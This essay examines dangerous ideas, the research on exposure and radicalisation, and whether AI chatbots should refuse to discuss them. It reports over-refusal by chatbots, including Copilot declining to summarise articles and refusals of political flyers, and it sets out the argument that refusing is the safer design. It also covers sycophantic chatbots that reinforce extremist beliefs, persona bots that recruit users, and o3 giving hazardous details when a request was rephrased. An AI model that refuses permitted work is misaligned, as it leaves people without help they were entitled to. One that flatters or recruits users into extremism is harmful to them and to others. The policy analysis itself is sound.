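# Dangerous ideas, the harm exposure does, and when AI systems should refuse to discuss them

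## What counts as a dangerous idea, and what it means for exposure to cause harm

A dangerous idea is a doctrine, argument or claim that could lead some people who accept it to do serious harm. States and churches have long banned books for this reason, and companies that build AI chatbots now face a similar decision whenever a user asks about such an idea. Some people think a chatbot should discuss any idea freely, others think it should refuse to discuss the worst ones, and others think it should answer but argue against them. Much of the disagreement is about facts, namely how much harm exposure to a dangerous idea causes, which people it affects, and how it leads them to act.

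A chatbot might be asked to summarize a terrorist's manifesto, make the best case for human extinction, write a leaflet recruiting people to a violent group, or explain how to build a bomb. A crude filter would probably block all four requests. Only the bomb request asks for operational help, meaning information or planning that makes a harmful act easier to carry out. The other three ask the chatbot to present reasons, although the leaflet is a harder case. It would save a recruiter some work, but it would offer its readers a motive without teaching them anything about explosives.

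OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, draws its lines in roughly these places. Libertarian Guide's *OpenAI* reproduces a company statement that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" so long as the model is not causing significant harm. The same rules bar detailed bomb-making instructions, and they also bar content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence, which catches the leaflet. A developer that refuses the leaflet is therefore relying on a separate claim, that persuasion itself does harm. (Incitement, the legal term for speech meant to bring about unlawful acts, is a narrower category.)

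In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls detailed information such as a weapon blueprint a "data hazard". An "idea hazard" can be dangerous without such detail. The idea of a fission bomb may be all a capable physicist needs, so the line between ideas and operational help is not perfectly clear. Bostrom distinguishes both from an "ideological hazard", where information leads someone in a bad direction because of what that person already believes. His example is a man who obeys every command in his scripture and then learns that one of them is to drink sea water, information that is harmless to everyone else.

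### Three kinds of dangerous idea

A doctrine that justifies violence holds that some group or institution is an enemy and that killing is permissible or even a duty. *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel about a white-supremacist revolution in the United States, contains such a doctrine. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) lists the novel among books that researchers have linked to the radicalisation of terrorists, including in the Oklahoma City bombing case.

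Philosophical arguments with repugnant conclusions work differently, because they start from premises that many people find plausible. One argument for human extinction starts from the premises that sparing a possible person suffering is good, even if that person never exists to appreciate it, and that missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists to miss it. Since every life contains some suffering, never being born has an advantage over being born and no drawback. It is therefore wrong to have children, and if everyone acted rightly, humanity would die out. The worry is that a reader will conclude that existing lives should be ended too, which does not follow from the argument.

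Some dangerous ideas are factual claims that feed hatred. A famous example is *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that purports to record a Jewish plot to rule the world. Because it is false, a chatbot can at least correct it. But true claims can feed hatred too. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe propagandists who pick out mainstream news reports of attacks on a group and pass them on to an audience that identifies with the victims. The selection can cause harm even when each report is accurate.

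A real manifesto often combines all of this with practical instructions, so an AI system asked to summarise one may need to discuss some parts and decline others. Calling an idea dangerous doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Bostrom points out that abolition is the radical ideology in a society that keeps slaves.

### Exposure, agreement and action

Exposure to an idea means only that a person has encountered it. Historians, content moderators and worried parents read extremist material without believing it. For *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information*, Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,495 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 13.6% had at some time searched for content, such as manifestos or videos, by people who had committed violence for a political, religious or social goal.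 Only 2.1% had searched for information on using weapons or making bombs for such violence. People may well under-report the second kind of search, but about six times as many respondents reported searching for content by violent extremists as for information on weapons or bombs.

The form of exposure may also matter. A dry summary and a leaflet can contain the same doctrine, but Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid presentation triggers psychological processes that plain prose would not. Researchers also distinguish finding material by accident from seeking it out, and reading it from posting or interacting. A chatbot user who asks for a manifesto is both seeking out material and interacting.

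Agreeing with an idea is a further step, and acting on it is another. Cognitive radicalisation means coming to support or justify violence for a cause, while behavioural radicalisation means taking part in it. The gap between the two is one of the field's central puzzles. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) ask in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* why most people in similar conditions never radicalise, and why most of those who do never turn to violence.

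Surveys nearly always measure the cognitive kind, and the questions can be broad. Schumann and colleagues, for example, asked people whether violence is sometimes necessary to fight very unjust things. An admirer of the wartime French Resistance could agree without being a danger to anyone. A rise in such scores is a reason for concern, but the scores don't measure how many attacks take place.

### Correlation and counterfactual effect

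Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who have read a certain manifesto support violence, compared with 20 of every 1,000 who have not. This correlation doesn't show that the manifesto caused the extra 80 to support violence. If 90 of the 100 already supported it before they read the manifesto, only the other 10 came to support it afterwards, and some of them might have done so anyway. The relevant measure for policy is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with exposure and what would have happened without it.

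A before-and-after comparison does not fully capture this either, because some of the 90 might have drifted away from their views if they had not found material that supported them. Schumann and colleagues draw on the reinforcing spirals model, in which people choose material that fits their beliefs and the material mainly keeps those beliefs in place. Under this model, a manifesto could affect readers even if their opinions never visibly change.

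There is good evidence that people who seek out extreme material already differ from other people before they see it. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 US adults in the second half of 2020 and matched it, where they could, to attitudes the same people had reported in a 2018 survey. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist YouTube channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. Hostility to women in 2018 predicted viewing in 2020. The model's estimate of viewing time was about five seconds a week for people at the bottom of the hostility scale and 51 minutes for those at the top. Some viewers may have absorbed their resentment from YouTube before 2018, so these results don't rule out an effect of the videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation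 systems has limited polarization effects* objects more generally that studies of this type correlate viewing with attitudes but don't estimate how a change in viewing would change those attitudes.

Exposure and radicalisation can be correlated because another trait contributes to both. Wolfowicz and colleagues note in the 2022 review that people with low self-control may spend more time online, run into more radical content and also be more prone to radicalise. Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who watches a video, the two groups will be alike on average in self-control, resentment and everything else, so the video caused any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce.

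### How to read r, g and a confidence interval

The 2022 review combined surveys and put the correlation (r) between passive exposure to radical content online and cognitive radicalisation at 0.24. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variance (the spread of people's scores around the average) in one quantity that the other accounts for. Exposure therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in attitudes (0.24² ≈ 0.058). This does not show that exposure changes attitudes, because the figure would be the same if attitudes drove exposure.

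The figure also comes mostly from correlations without adjustment for other traits, which the reviewers preferred because they are easier to compare across studies. In wider research on media effects, adjustment has roughly halved some estimates. If that happened here, r would fall to 0.12 and the share of variance explained to about 1.4%.

Experiments usually report a standardised difference, g. To calculate it, researchers subtract the unexposed group's average score from the exposed group's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. They then reduce the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. With two groups of 20 people, the reduction is about 2%.

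For one-off exposure to media that might radicalise, the review found an effect of g = 0.08. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the exposed group has about a 52% chance of scoring higher than a random person from the comparison group, where no effect would give 50%. The formula for this chance is Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

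A 95% confidence interval shows how precise each of these estimates is. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For r = 0.24 the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.31, or roughly 3% to 10% of variance. For g = 0.08 it runs from −0.03 to 0.19, so the experiments are compatible with no effect and also with one that would raise the 52% figure to 55%. These intervals account for random sampling error but not for flaws in a study's design, so a narrow interval does not make a confounded correlation trustworthy.

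With groups of equal size, g = 0.08 converts to an r of about 0.04, a sixth of the survey figure. Selection could explain much of that gap, but so could the amount of exposure, since an experiment tests the effect of a single viewing, while a survey may pick up the effects of years of viewing.

The 52% figure doesn't show that exposure is harmless. If exposure raised everyone's score by 0.08 standard deviations, the share of people with extreme scores, more than three standard deviations above the original average, would rise from about 1.35 to 1.75 in 1,000, an increase of nearly a third. Radicalisation may not work this way. The same average effect could also arise if exposure had no effect on most people and a large effect on a few susceptible users, those more likely than most to move towards harm after a given exposure.

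### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict all kinds of text, and most of its refusals come from the training that follows. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the two usual steps in this later training. In instruction fine-tuning, developers give the model sample prompts with ideal responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or other models rank alternative responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like those ranked higher.

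Training a model to judge whether a prompt looks malicious can make refusal depend on surface wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, gave full technical details in reply to one phrasing of a hazardous request and refused another phrasing that asked for the same facts. The paper's replacement method, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, bases the reward on the answer instead. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving safe high-level guidance, and declining with a reason and an alternative. Developers score each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for compliance with a written safety policy, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

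Suppose, with invented scores for usefulness and safety, that a detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy earns 0.9 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal is safe but not very useful, so it might earn 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous specifics could earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours it.

The approach then depends on what the policy counts as unsafe. For wrongdoing, OpenAI's test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. This test works well for the bomb request but is much less useful for the extinction argument, which lowers no practical barrier. More than half of the roughly 9,000 prompts in the evaluation also concerned illicit wrongdoing, so the method's reported gains in safety and helpfulness are weaker evidence about ideas than about instructions.

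Written rules guide the training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company's models should never facilitate terrorism or other acts of violence, but acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully follow the document. Researchers elsewhere have also moved away from refusing with only "I can't help with that". *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, keeps the same boundary between answering and refusing but tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

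### The range of responses

Refusal is one option among several. Here is what each would mean for the user who wants the best case for human extinction.

| Response | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Full answer | The argument in its strongest form |
| Answer with context | The argument, with its background and what it does not imply |
| Answer with challenge | The argument, followed by the best objections to its premises |
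| Partial answer | An outline of the reasoning, but no essay written to win converts |
| Refusal | No argument, perhaps with an explanation |
| Referral to help | A crisis line or other support, if the user seems to be at risk |

Challenging an idea is in some tension with OpenAI's aim, set out in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, of not steering users with an agenda. Refusal can be excessive. El Touny found that Microsoft's Copilot would not summarise a published article and a think-tank report on AI in the Gaza war, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did. If those summaries would have done no significant harm, Copilot's response was an over-refusal. A user's stated intent can also change which response is right. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a user who announces a plan to hurt people is refused even general information that anyone else could have. Referral can be combined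 with most of the other responses, and a user who asks about extinction after writing about wanting to die may need a crisis line however the model responds to the argument.

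## The case for discussing any idea

Hardly anyone thinks that all speech should be free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* notes that no philosopher in the debate defends a right to threaten people, bribe a guard or tell a murderer where his victim is. People who want chatbots to discuss any idea usually accept limits of this kind, so they can let a chatbot refuse to help someone carry out a harmful act. But they think a chatbot should explain any doctrine, and make the best case for it on request, even though some people who accept it may do harm.

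### Mill on why mistaken opinions need a hearing

The best-known arguments come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill pointed out that people who suppress an opinion may be wrong about it. Even a mostly false opinion may contain some truth that the accepted view leaves out.

Mill argues that people can trust a belief only because critics have had every chance to refute it. If a government banned criticism of a drug, for example, the lack of published criticism would no longer be evidence that the drug was safe. The philosopher C. L. Ten, on The Victorian Web, treats this as a separate argument, which answers an objection based on the courts. Courts stay open even though they sometimes convict innocent people, and a government with good grounds for thinking an opinion false and harmful might argue that the risk of error is no reason to give up censorship either. But a court can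 still hear new evidence after it convicts an innocent man, while a censor keeps the evidence of his own mistake from coming out.

Mill also argued for challenging accepted views that are entirely right. People who never hear their beliefs challenged tend to hold them as prejudices, and can't explain or defend them. Eventually the belief becomes a "mere formal profession" with little effect on how they live. If a true belief has no opponents, Mill thought people should invent some and give them "the strongest arguments which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". A chatbot can do this for anyone who asks. Most people believe that humanity should continue, but many would struggle to say which premise of the argument for extinction is false, and a chatbot that won't state the argument is unlikely to help them find out.

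According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill argued that open discussion is a better way to find the truth than letting an arbiter decide what people may hear. He did not claim that truth always wins. He expected the main benefit to go to calm bystanders rather than committed partisans on either side. That reasoning fits a public debate better than a private chat with an AI system, where the only audience may be a partisan who has asked for one side. Such a user can always ask for the other side but may not want to.

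These arguments depend on predictions about what suppression does. *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012), asks whether suppressing a claim known to be false would obscure the truth. The notes also point out that if free speech matters because it spreads true beliefs, security or some other value could outweigh it in a particular case.

### The corn dealer

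Mill knew that speech could be harmful. His example is the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. He thought newspapers should be free to print it, but that the state could justly punish someone who delivered it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, or who handed the same mob a placard. The opinion is identical in each case. The difference is that newspaper readers have time to hear a reply before anyone acts, and the mob does not. (The US Supreme Court took a similar view of timing in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*.)

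The example suggests that, for chatbots, the user's situation matters more than the topic. A student who asks for the case that private property is robbery is like the newspaper reader. A user who says he and his friends are outside their landlord's house with a can of petrol, and asks for a speech to rouse them, is much more like the man addressing the mob. A chatbot could refuse him and still discuss the same opinion with the student.

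The test is harder to apply when the user says nothing about the situation. He could ask for the speech on Monday and read it to the mob on Friday. Mill's approach would let the chatbot answer because someone would still have four days to argue back, but that is reassuring only if someone does.

### Scanlon's principle

In 1972 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to protect speech without relying on Mill's predictions. He proposed that two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on speech. One is the harm that listeners suffer by coming to believe something false. The other is the harm that listeners do to other people, if the speech contributed only by persuading them that the act was worth doing. Scanlon called this the Millian Principle, and MIT OpenCourseWare sets out his defence of it roughly as follows:

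1. A government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still seeing themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
2. People who see themselves this way must decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting.
3. If they let the government block speech because it might mislead them, they give up material they need in order to decide for themselves.
4. The same is true of speech in favour of breaking the law, because citizens need to hear the case in order to judge whether to obey.
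5. So a legitimate government can't appeal to either kind of harm when it restricts speech.

Suppose a pamphlet argues that a factory is poisoning a town and that somebody should burn it down. A reader thinks it over, agrees, and sets the fire. Under Scanlon's principle, the fire is no reason to ban the pamphlet, because the reader used their own judgement in deciding to set it. If the pamphlet had also contained the code for the factory's alarm, the government could restrict it for that reason. Scanlon's example of speech that supplies means is a recipe for nerve gas. His distinction between giving people reasons and giving them means resembles the one between a dangerous idea and operational help.

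Some speech gives a person both a reason to act and help in acting. The MIT notes give the example of telling a robber that a particular bank has lax security, which is a reason to choose that bank and also helps in robbing it. The principle is also narrower than it may seem, because it excludes certain justifications for restricting speech and does not protect any particular act of speech. A town could still stop someone from reading the pamphlet through a loudspeaker at 3 a.m., since its reason would be the noise.

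### What Scanlon gave up and what he kept

Scanlon soon had doubts. In *Freedom of expression and categories of expression* (1979, reprinted 2003), he based free speech on the interests of the people it affects. Speakers want to reach and influence others, audiences want information and opinions to make up their minds, and third parties benefit from living in a society with healthy politics and culture.

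Scanlon's original principle protected too much speech. It held that the harm of giving people false beliefs could not justify a restriction, so it protected even false advertising. But people who are trying to decide for themselves are usually better off without fraudulent information. Critics added that autonomous people also have an interest in not being murdered by someone a speaker has incited.

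In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), Scanlon calls his earlier appeal to autonomy a mistake, but he still accepts the principle for public discourse, meaning discussion of how people should govern themselves. A government can't restrict political speech on the grounds that it will mislead citizens, because citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government with the power to stop them being misled would clearly threaten that interest. It may be able to ban false advertising because that power doesn't pose the same threat.

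Scanlon's later view is more plausible but gives less protection to dangerous ideas. It depends on a judgement about how governments would use a power, the sort of prediction he had hoped to avoid. The 2011 paper also restates only the part of the principle about false beliefs, but a defender of free discussion who wants to protect a violent manifesto also needs the part about harmful acts.

The argument for extinction is not mainly about government, so it may fall outside public discourse in this sense. But Scanlon thinks free speech also protects people's interest in deciding how to conduct their private lives, which surely includes whether to have children. Some philosophers still use Scanlon's original theory. Godfrey-Smith (2026) draws on it to defend broad tolerance of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

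### A few companies and hundreds of millions of users

A company that trains its chatbot to refuse a topic affects everyone who uses the chatbot, whereas a librarian who refuses to lend a book affects only the readers at one library. The chatbot's users may also never learn that the rule exists. In a report for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) warn that AI systems could become "algorithmic gatekeepers of public discourse". They argue that models which refuse lawful topics, or consistently favour some views, can entrench orthodoxies without anyone announcing them.

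A report by The Future of Free Speech examined models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. None of the companies meaningfully disclosed its training data, and their rules on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a given refusal comes from a real safety concern, a political preference or an accident of training. The organization still infers that company decisions matter a great deal, because the models respond differently even though their training data are probably similar.

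Another study suggests that governments may also influence models' answers. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten widely used models for flyers and poems criticising governments and political leaders. Its study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, found that the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones, such as China and Saudi Arabia. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the board, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models are reflecting the speech limits of repressive states and imposing them on users everywhere. The refusal rates alone don't show whether the models picked up the pattern from their training text or developers made them cautious about local law, but either could affect someone in London who wants a flyer criticising the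 Saudi government.

This evidence gives some support to an older argument based on distrust of censors. Governments have often used wartime laws against dangerous sedition to silence legitimate protest, and many defenders of free speech conclude that nobody should have the power to suppress dangerous ideas, even if its current holder would use it well. A company that can train a model to refuse to discuss extremist doctrine can use the same methods to make it refuse to discuss criticism of a government, and may be pressured to do so.

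Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues still call safeguards "natural and necessary", given the risk that people will use AI to incite violence or commit crimes, but they want the restrictions to be clear and proportionate. OpenAI's statement that no idea is inherently off limits is at least as permissive on paper as their position.

### Who asks about dangerous ideas

Historians need to read propaganda, and content moderators need to recognise it. A novelist writing about a recruiter has to make him persuasive, or readers won't understand why anyone joins. A mother whose son has started quoting a manifesto needs to know what it says and why it appeals to him, so a summary that leaves out the appeal won't help her much.

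In Schumann and colleagues' UK survey, roughly one in seven people had searched for violent extremists' content, and very few of them can have been planning an attack. A chatbot that refuses them all treats each of them as a suspect. Many philosophers think censorship is insulting because it treats adults like children who can't make up their own minds.

Refusal may also interfere with people's thinking. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that people often need to put their thoughts into words and discuss them with someone else before they can judge them properly. A user who is half convinced by a doctrine may want to do that with a chatbot. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, has published a similar argument about AI, that people should "not cut off access to ideas and information that may challenge us".

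Even someone who thinks a few of these conversations are harmful has a reason to write a narrow rule. Vague rules deter or block legitimate speech along with harmful speech, so some legal theorists recommend leaving a margin for error by allowing some harmful speech. The same reasoning applies to training a model, because developers can't foresee every harmless request it will mistake for a dangerous one.

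### Children and people in crisis

These arguments assume that the listener is a competent adult, but some chatbot users are twelve years old, and some are psychotic or suicidal. Mill limited his principle of liberty to people with mature faculties, and Scanlon accepted some restrictions where people temporarily can't reason well, as when someone shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre.

Defenders of free discussion can accept a different response for a child, or for a user who has just written about wanting to die, without accepting a ban on the topic for everyone else. But a chatbot often can't tell who is asking. If it answers everyone, it will answer some people who are in no state to weigh the argument, but refusing everyone would turn away many more who can weigh it. The choice depends on how many users are vulnerable and how much the answer harms them, so autonomy doesn't settle it.

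### When the chatbot writes the argument

Unlike a library, which stores manifestos that other people wrote, a chatbot can write a new one. It has no beliefs to express in the way a human author does, so defending its output as free speech may seem odd.

The arguments from Mill and Scanlon, however, mostly concern the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead, so the people with the strongest complaint would be the living adults who want to read it. Similarly, a user can have an interest in reading a good argument whether or not its author has any rights.

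This reply works best for a user who wants to understand an idea. It is less convincing for someone who wants fifty versions of a recruiting leaflet, since the leaflets are for other people, who could learn about the doctrine without them. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that seven of the eight models were more willing to write abstract arguments than social media posts on the same controversial topics, which may reflect a similar distinction. Scanlon's principle also assumes that listeners use their own judgement. If a chatbot persuaded people by exploiting their fears or weaknesses, the principle would give it much less protection.

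### Companies and the state

Technology companies, unlike governments, can't imprison people for what they say. On one common view, they are as free to decline to write something as newspapers are to reject articles. Scanlon's 1972 argument doesn't refute this view, because it concerns the authority of governments. International human rights law does not legally bind the companies either, as Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge.

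Defenders of free discussion can reply that people lose access to an idea no matter who withholds it. Mill worried about social pressure as well as the law. The philosopher Matthew Kramer goes further and argues that large social media platforms have become public forums, with roughly the same duty as a state to stay neutral between views. It is not clear that his argument extends to chatbots, whose conversations are usually private.

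The reply is stronger when users have alternatives. When Copilot refused to summarise the articles on Gaza in El Touny's test, three other chatbots did so. In that situation, one company's refusal is closer to a newspaper's rejection than to a ban. If every major company adopted the same rules, whether through imitation or government pressure, users would have far fewer alternatives. Government rules meant to make chatbots more open could also be risky. In July 2026 The Future of Free Speech told the US Federal Trade Commission that the agency's proposed policy against "suppression of accuracy in AI systems" would itself violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

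## The case for restricting dangerous ideas

The arguments for open discussion mostly concern the people who speak and the people who choose to listen. Those who favour restriction worry more about third parties. When a pamphlet persuades a reader to burn down a factory, the reader has used his own judgement, but a night watchman who dies in the fire had no say.

### Howard's argument from risk

The political philosopher Jeffrey Howard thinks people have a moral duty to avoid dangerous speech, which he defines as speech that risks inspiring listeners to commit criminal violence. *Should we ban dangerous speech?* (Howard, 2018) begins with Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a black church in South Carolina in 2015. In his manifesto, Roof pointed to the influence of a website that catalogued crimes by black Americans against white Americans and defended segregation. Howard says only that,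 for all we know, the nine would still be alive if Roof had never seen such material. The case illustrates the harm Howard has in mind but can't show how often it happens.

Howard's *Dangerous Speech* (2019) argues from three premises. The first is that people have a duty not to expose others to unjustified risks. A driver who races past a school for fun breaches this duty even if he hits nobody, but an ambulance driver who speeds past it on an emergency call might not, because the emergency may justify the risk.

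The second premise is that persuading someone to do wrong can expose others to such a risk. Handing a gun to a man who is furious with his neighbour endangers the neighbour, and so does talking the man into using a gun he already owns.

The third premise is that the listener's responsibility does not cancel the speaker's. If a woman talks her brother into a murder, he is fully responsible for it, but few people would conclude that she did nothing wrong. The premise conflicts with Scanlon's 1972 principle, which disregards harm caused when a listener finds the speaker's reasons convincing.

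That example is easy because the sister wants a particular person dead. It is less obvious that a writer wrongs anyone by publishing an argument that one reader in a million acts on. In that case the first premise matters most, because the risk may be small enough, or the argument valuable enough, to justify publication.

Scanlon's critics pointed out that autonomous adults also want to avoid being murdered. Howard (2019) adds in *Free Speech and Hate Speech* that such adults could coherently ask their government to outlaw speech that inspires attacks on them. Other defenders of free speech argue that a democracy must let its citizens debate any proposal, including the abolition of democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why anyone should accept a conception of democracy that lets democracy destroy itself.

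### When a duty justifies a restriction

Howard separates whether people have a duty to avoid some kind of speech from whether anyone should enforce that duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on his work, describes several tests that a restriction has to pass.

Suppose a man posts a call to attack a local mosque. If he had a duty not to post it, he may be liable to pay a fine, but a death sentence would be disproportionate. A law that treats him fairly could still do too much harm to other people, for instance by making journalists afraid to quote the post. The law must also be necessary, and it would not be if other people could prevent the violence by replying to the post.

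Howard thinks someone can consistently deny that dangerous speech is morally protected and still oppose laws against it. If governments would abuse the power to ban hate speech, the law might have to give people a right to say things they have a moral duty not to say. In *Setting Fire to Reason*, Howard (2026) rejects both sweeping prohibitions and near-absolute free speech.

AI companies could still be justified in restricting speech that governments should not restrict. If people ought not to write recruiting leaflets for violent groups, a company has a reason not to offer a chatbot that writes them on request, even where the leaflets are legal. A refusal also harms the user far less than a criminal conviction would. But the harm to everyone else may be substantial if the same rule also blocks historians and worried parents. A refusal is also unnecessary if the chatbot could make the idea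 harmless by rebutting it.

### Benesch's framework and a speech in Rwanda

Howard's argument doesn't provide a way to tell which speech is dangerous. In the early 2000s the legal scholar Susan Benesch noticed that political leaders in many countries had used strikingly similar rhetoric before outbreaks of mass violence. The Dangerous Speech Project, which she founded, uses the term "dangerous speech" for any communication that can make its audience more likely to attack people from another group, or to approve of such attacks. Its researchers assess speech by looking at the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. Speech must have an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience to count as dangerous, but the other three factors don't always have to contribute.

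In November 1992, 17 months before the Rwandan genocide, Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience that armed men had shot a Hutu, and implied that the killers were Tutsi. He went on to claim that "they only want to exterminate us". In this technique, known as "accusation in a mirror", the speaker accuses the intended victims of planning the violence he wants his own side to commit, so that attacking them looks like self-defence.

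His listeners had reason to be frightened, because Rwanda was in a civil war with a mainly Tutsi rebel army. Hutu extremists had also been spreading propaganda for years. In 1990 the newspaper *Kangura* had published the "Hutu Ten Commandments", which called the Tutsi a common enemy. The speaker, Mugesera, was a politician in a hard-line party, and the medium was a speech given in person at a party meeting. All five elements made the speech more dangerous. A Rwandan court later sentenced him to life in prison. The project calls the judgement that speech is dangerous "an educated guess" about the likely effect. It doesn't say that such speech causes killings, since people rarely kill for a single reason.

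A student who asks a chatbot to explain Mugesera's speech may read the same words, but no politician is delivering them to a crowd during a war. A user who asks for a new speech in the same style, about immigrants in his own town, is requesting an inflammatory message for an unknown audience. A developer could use the framework to justify answering the student and refusing the other user.

The framework barely applies to the argument for human extinction, because that argument singles out no group and the framework's definition of violence excludes incitement to self-harm. The project does not recommend censorship and would prefer to teach people to be less susceptible.

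### Idea hazards

Bostrom's work on information hazards suggests that a common objection to refusal, that anyone can find the same ideas online, is incomplete. An idea hazard, such as the idea of a fission bomb, can be dangerous without detailed instructions. Merely showing that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will do it. In terrorism, one such idea might be that a single attacker can get the whole world to read his manifesto.

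Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", which can arise even when an idea is already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless options, and discussion can draw attention to the most promising ones. If a chatbot told an angry user which doctrines had inspired the deadliest attacks, it would save him some searching, even though that information is already public.

These categories cover only some dangerous ideas. Bostrom considers only true information, so the *Protocols* fall outside his definition, and it is odd to call the claim that killing is a duty "information". He also lists risks without weighing them against the benefits of openness. He warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. For example, Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls "rather dull", and it became a bestseller.

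### Precaution when the cause is uncertain

People who favour restriction can rarely prove that a particular idea will lead to violence. Schauer points out in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?* that disputes about free speech differ in how much they depend on causation. When someone burns a cross next to a black family's home, there is little doubt that it causes fear, and the dispute is about whether the law may intervene. It is much less clear whether advocating terrorism makes terrorist acts more likely.

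The precautionary principle, best known from environmental policy, holds that people may act against a serious threat before they have conclusive evidence of it. Applied to chatbots, the argument is that wrongly refusing a user is the less serious mistake, because the user can usually look elsewhere, whereas an answer that helps someone carry out a massacre does irreversible harm. A developer who doesn't know whether an answer is dangerous should therefore lean towards refusing.

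But restrictions also carry uncertain risks, some of them serious. A government that gains the power to suppress ideas may use it against its critics for decades. If the mere possibility of grave harm were enough to rule something out, we could neither permit the speech nor ban it. The precautionary argument therefore needs at least some evidence that the idea leads to violence, and it is strongest when the restriction itself would do little harm. It supports refusing to write a recruiting leaflet for a violent group much more than it supports refusing to explain why people join.

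### The argument from scale

A popular chatbot talks to millions of people, far more than a human recruiter could. The argument from scale is that a risk too small to notice in one conversation will produce victims if there are enough conversations. Suppose one in every 10 million conversations about a violent doctrine leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened, and people have 50 million such conversations a year. The expected number of deaths is then five a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99% if the conversations are independent (1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.993).

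A developer sets one rule for all these conversations, so it can't defend the rule by saying that each conversation is almost certainly harmless. The Dangerous Speech Project supports part of this reasoning, noting that a few members of a group are usually susceptible even when the group as a whole is not. One example is Timothy McVeigh, who took some of his motivation from *The Turner Diaries* and killed 168 people in the Oklahoma City bombing.

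However, the figure of one in 10 million is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If the true figure were one in 10 billion, the expected toll would be one death every 200 years. The argument also leaves out any attacks that conversations prevent, so a real calculation would need to estimate the attacks they cause minus the attacks they prevent.

Small harms may also add up by gradually changing what people regard as normal. In an essay on hate speech, Howard quotes the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who argues that hatred of a group builds up slowly through remarks that may each be trivial. If he is right, investigators might be unable to trace an attack to any one conversation.

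### Private conversations and "terrorist chatbots"

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, argues that chatbots create a new setting for radicalisation. The usual worry about social media is harmful posts and contact between users, whereas ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) points to private chatbot conversations that can continue for a long time. A user can share a grievance, try out an extreme explanation for it and return to the subject the next day. Many chatbots are sycophantic and imitate human companionship, so the user may come to trust and depend on a system that keeps agreeing with him.

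On this view, a developer shouldn't judge each reply by itself, because a series of mild replies could reinforce a belief that no single reply would have created. ISD tested how chatbots respond to antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant themes. Such tests can show whether a chatbot encourages extreme views, but not how many real users then adopt them.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, warned in a 2025 report that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic". Terrorists would build these chatbots to draw users into extremism, and a person might radicalise just by talking to one. Hall himself talked to a supposed Islamic State commander that tried to recruit him on Character.ai, an app where users create AI personas. He also cited Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021 after weeks of conversation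 with a chatbot girlfriend on Replika.

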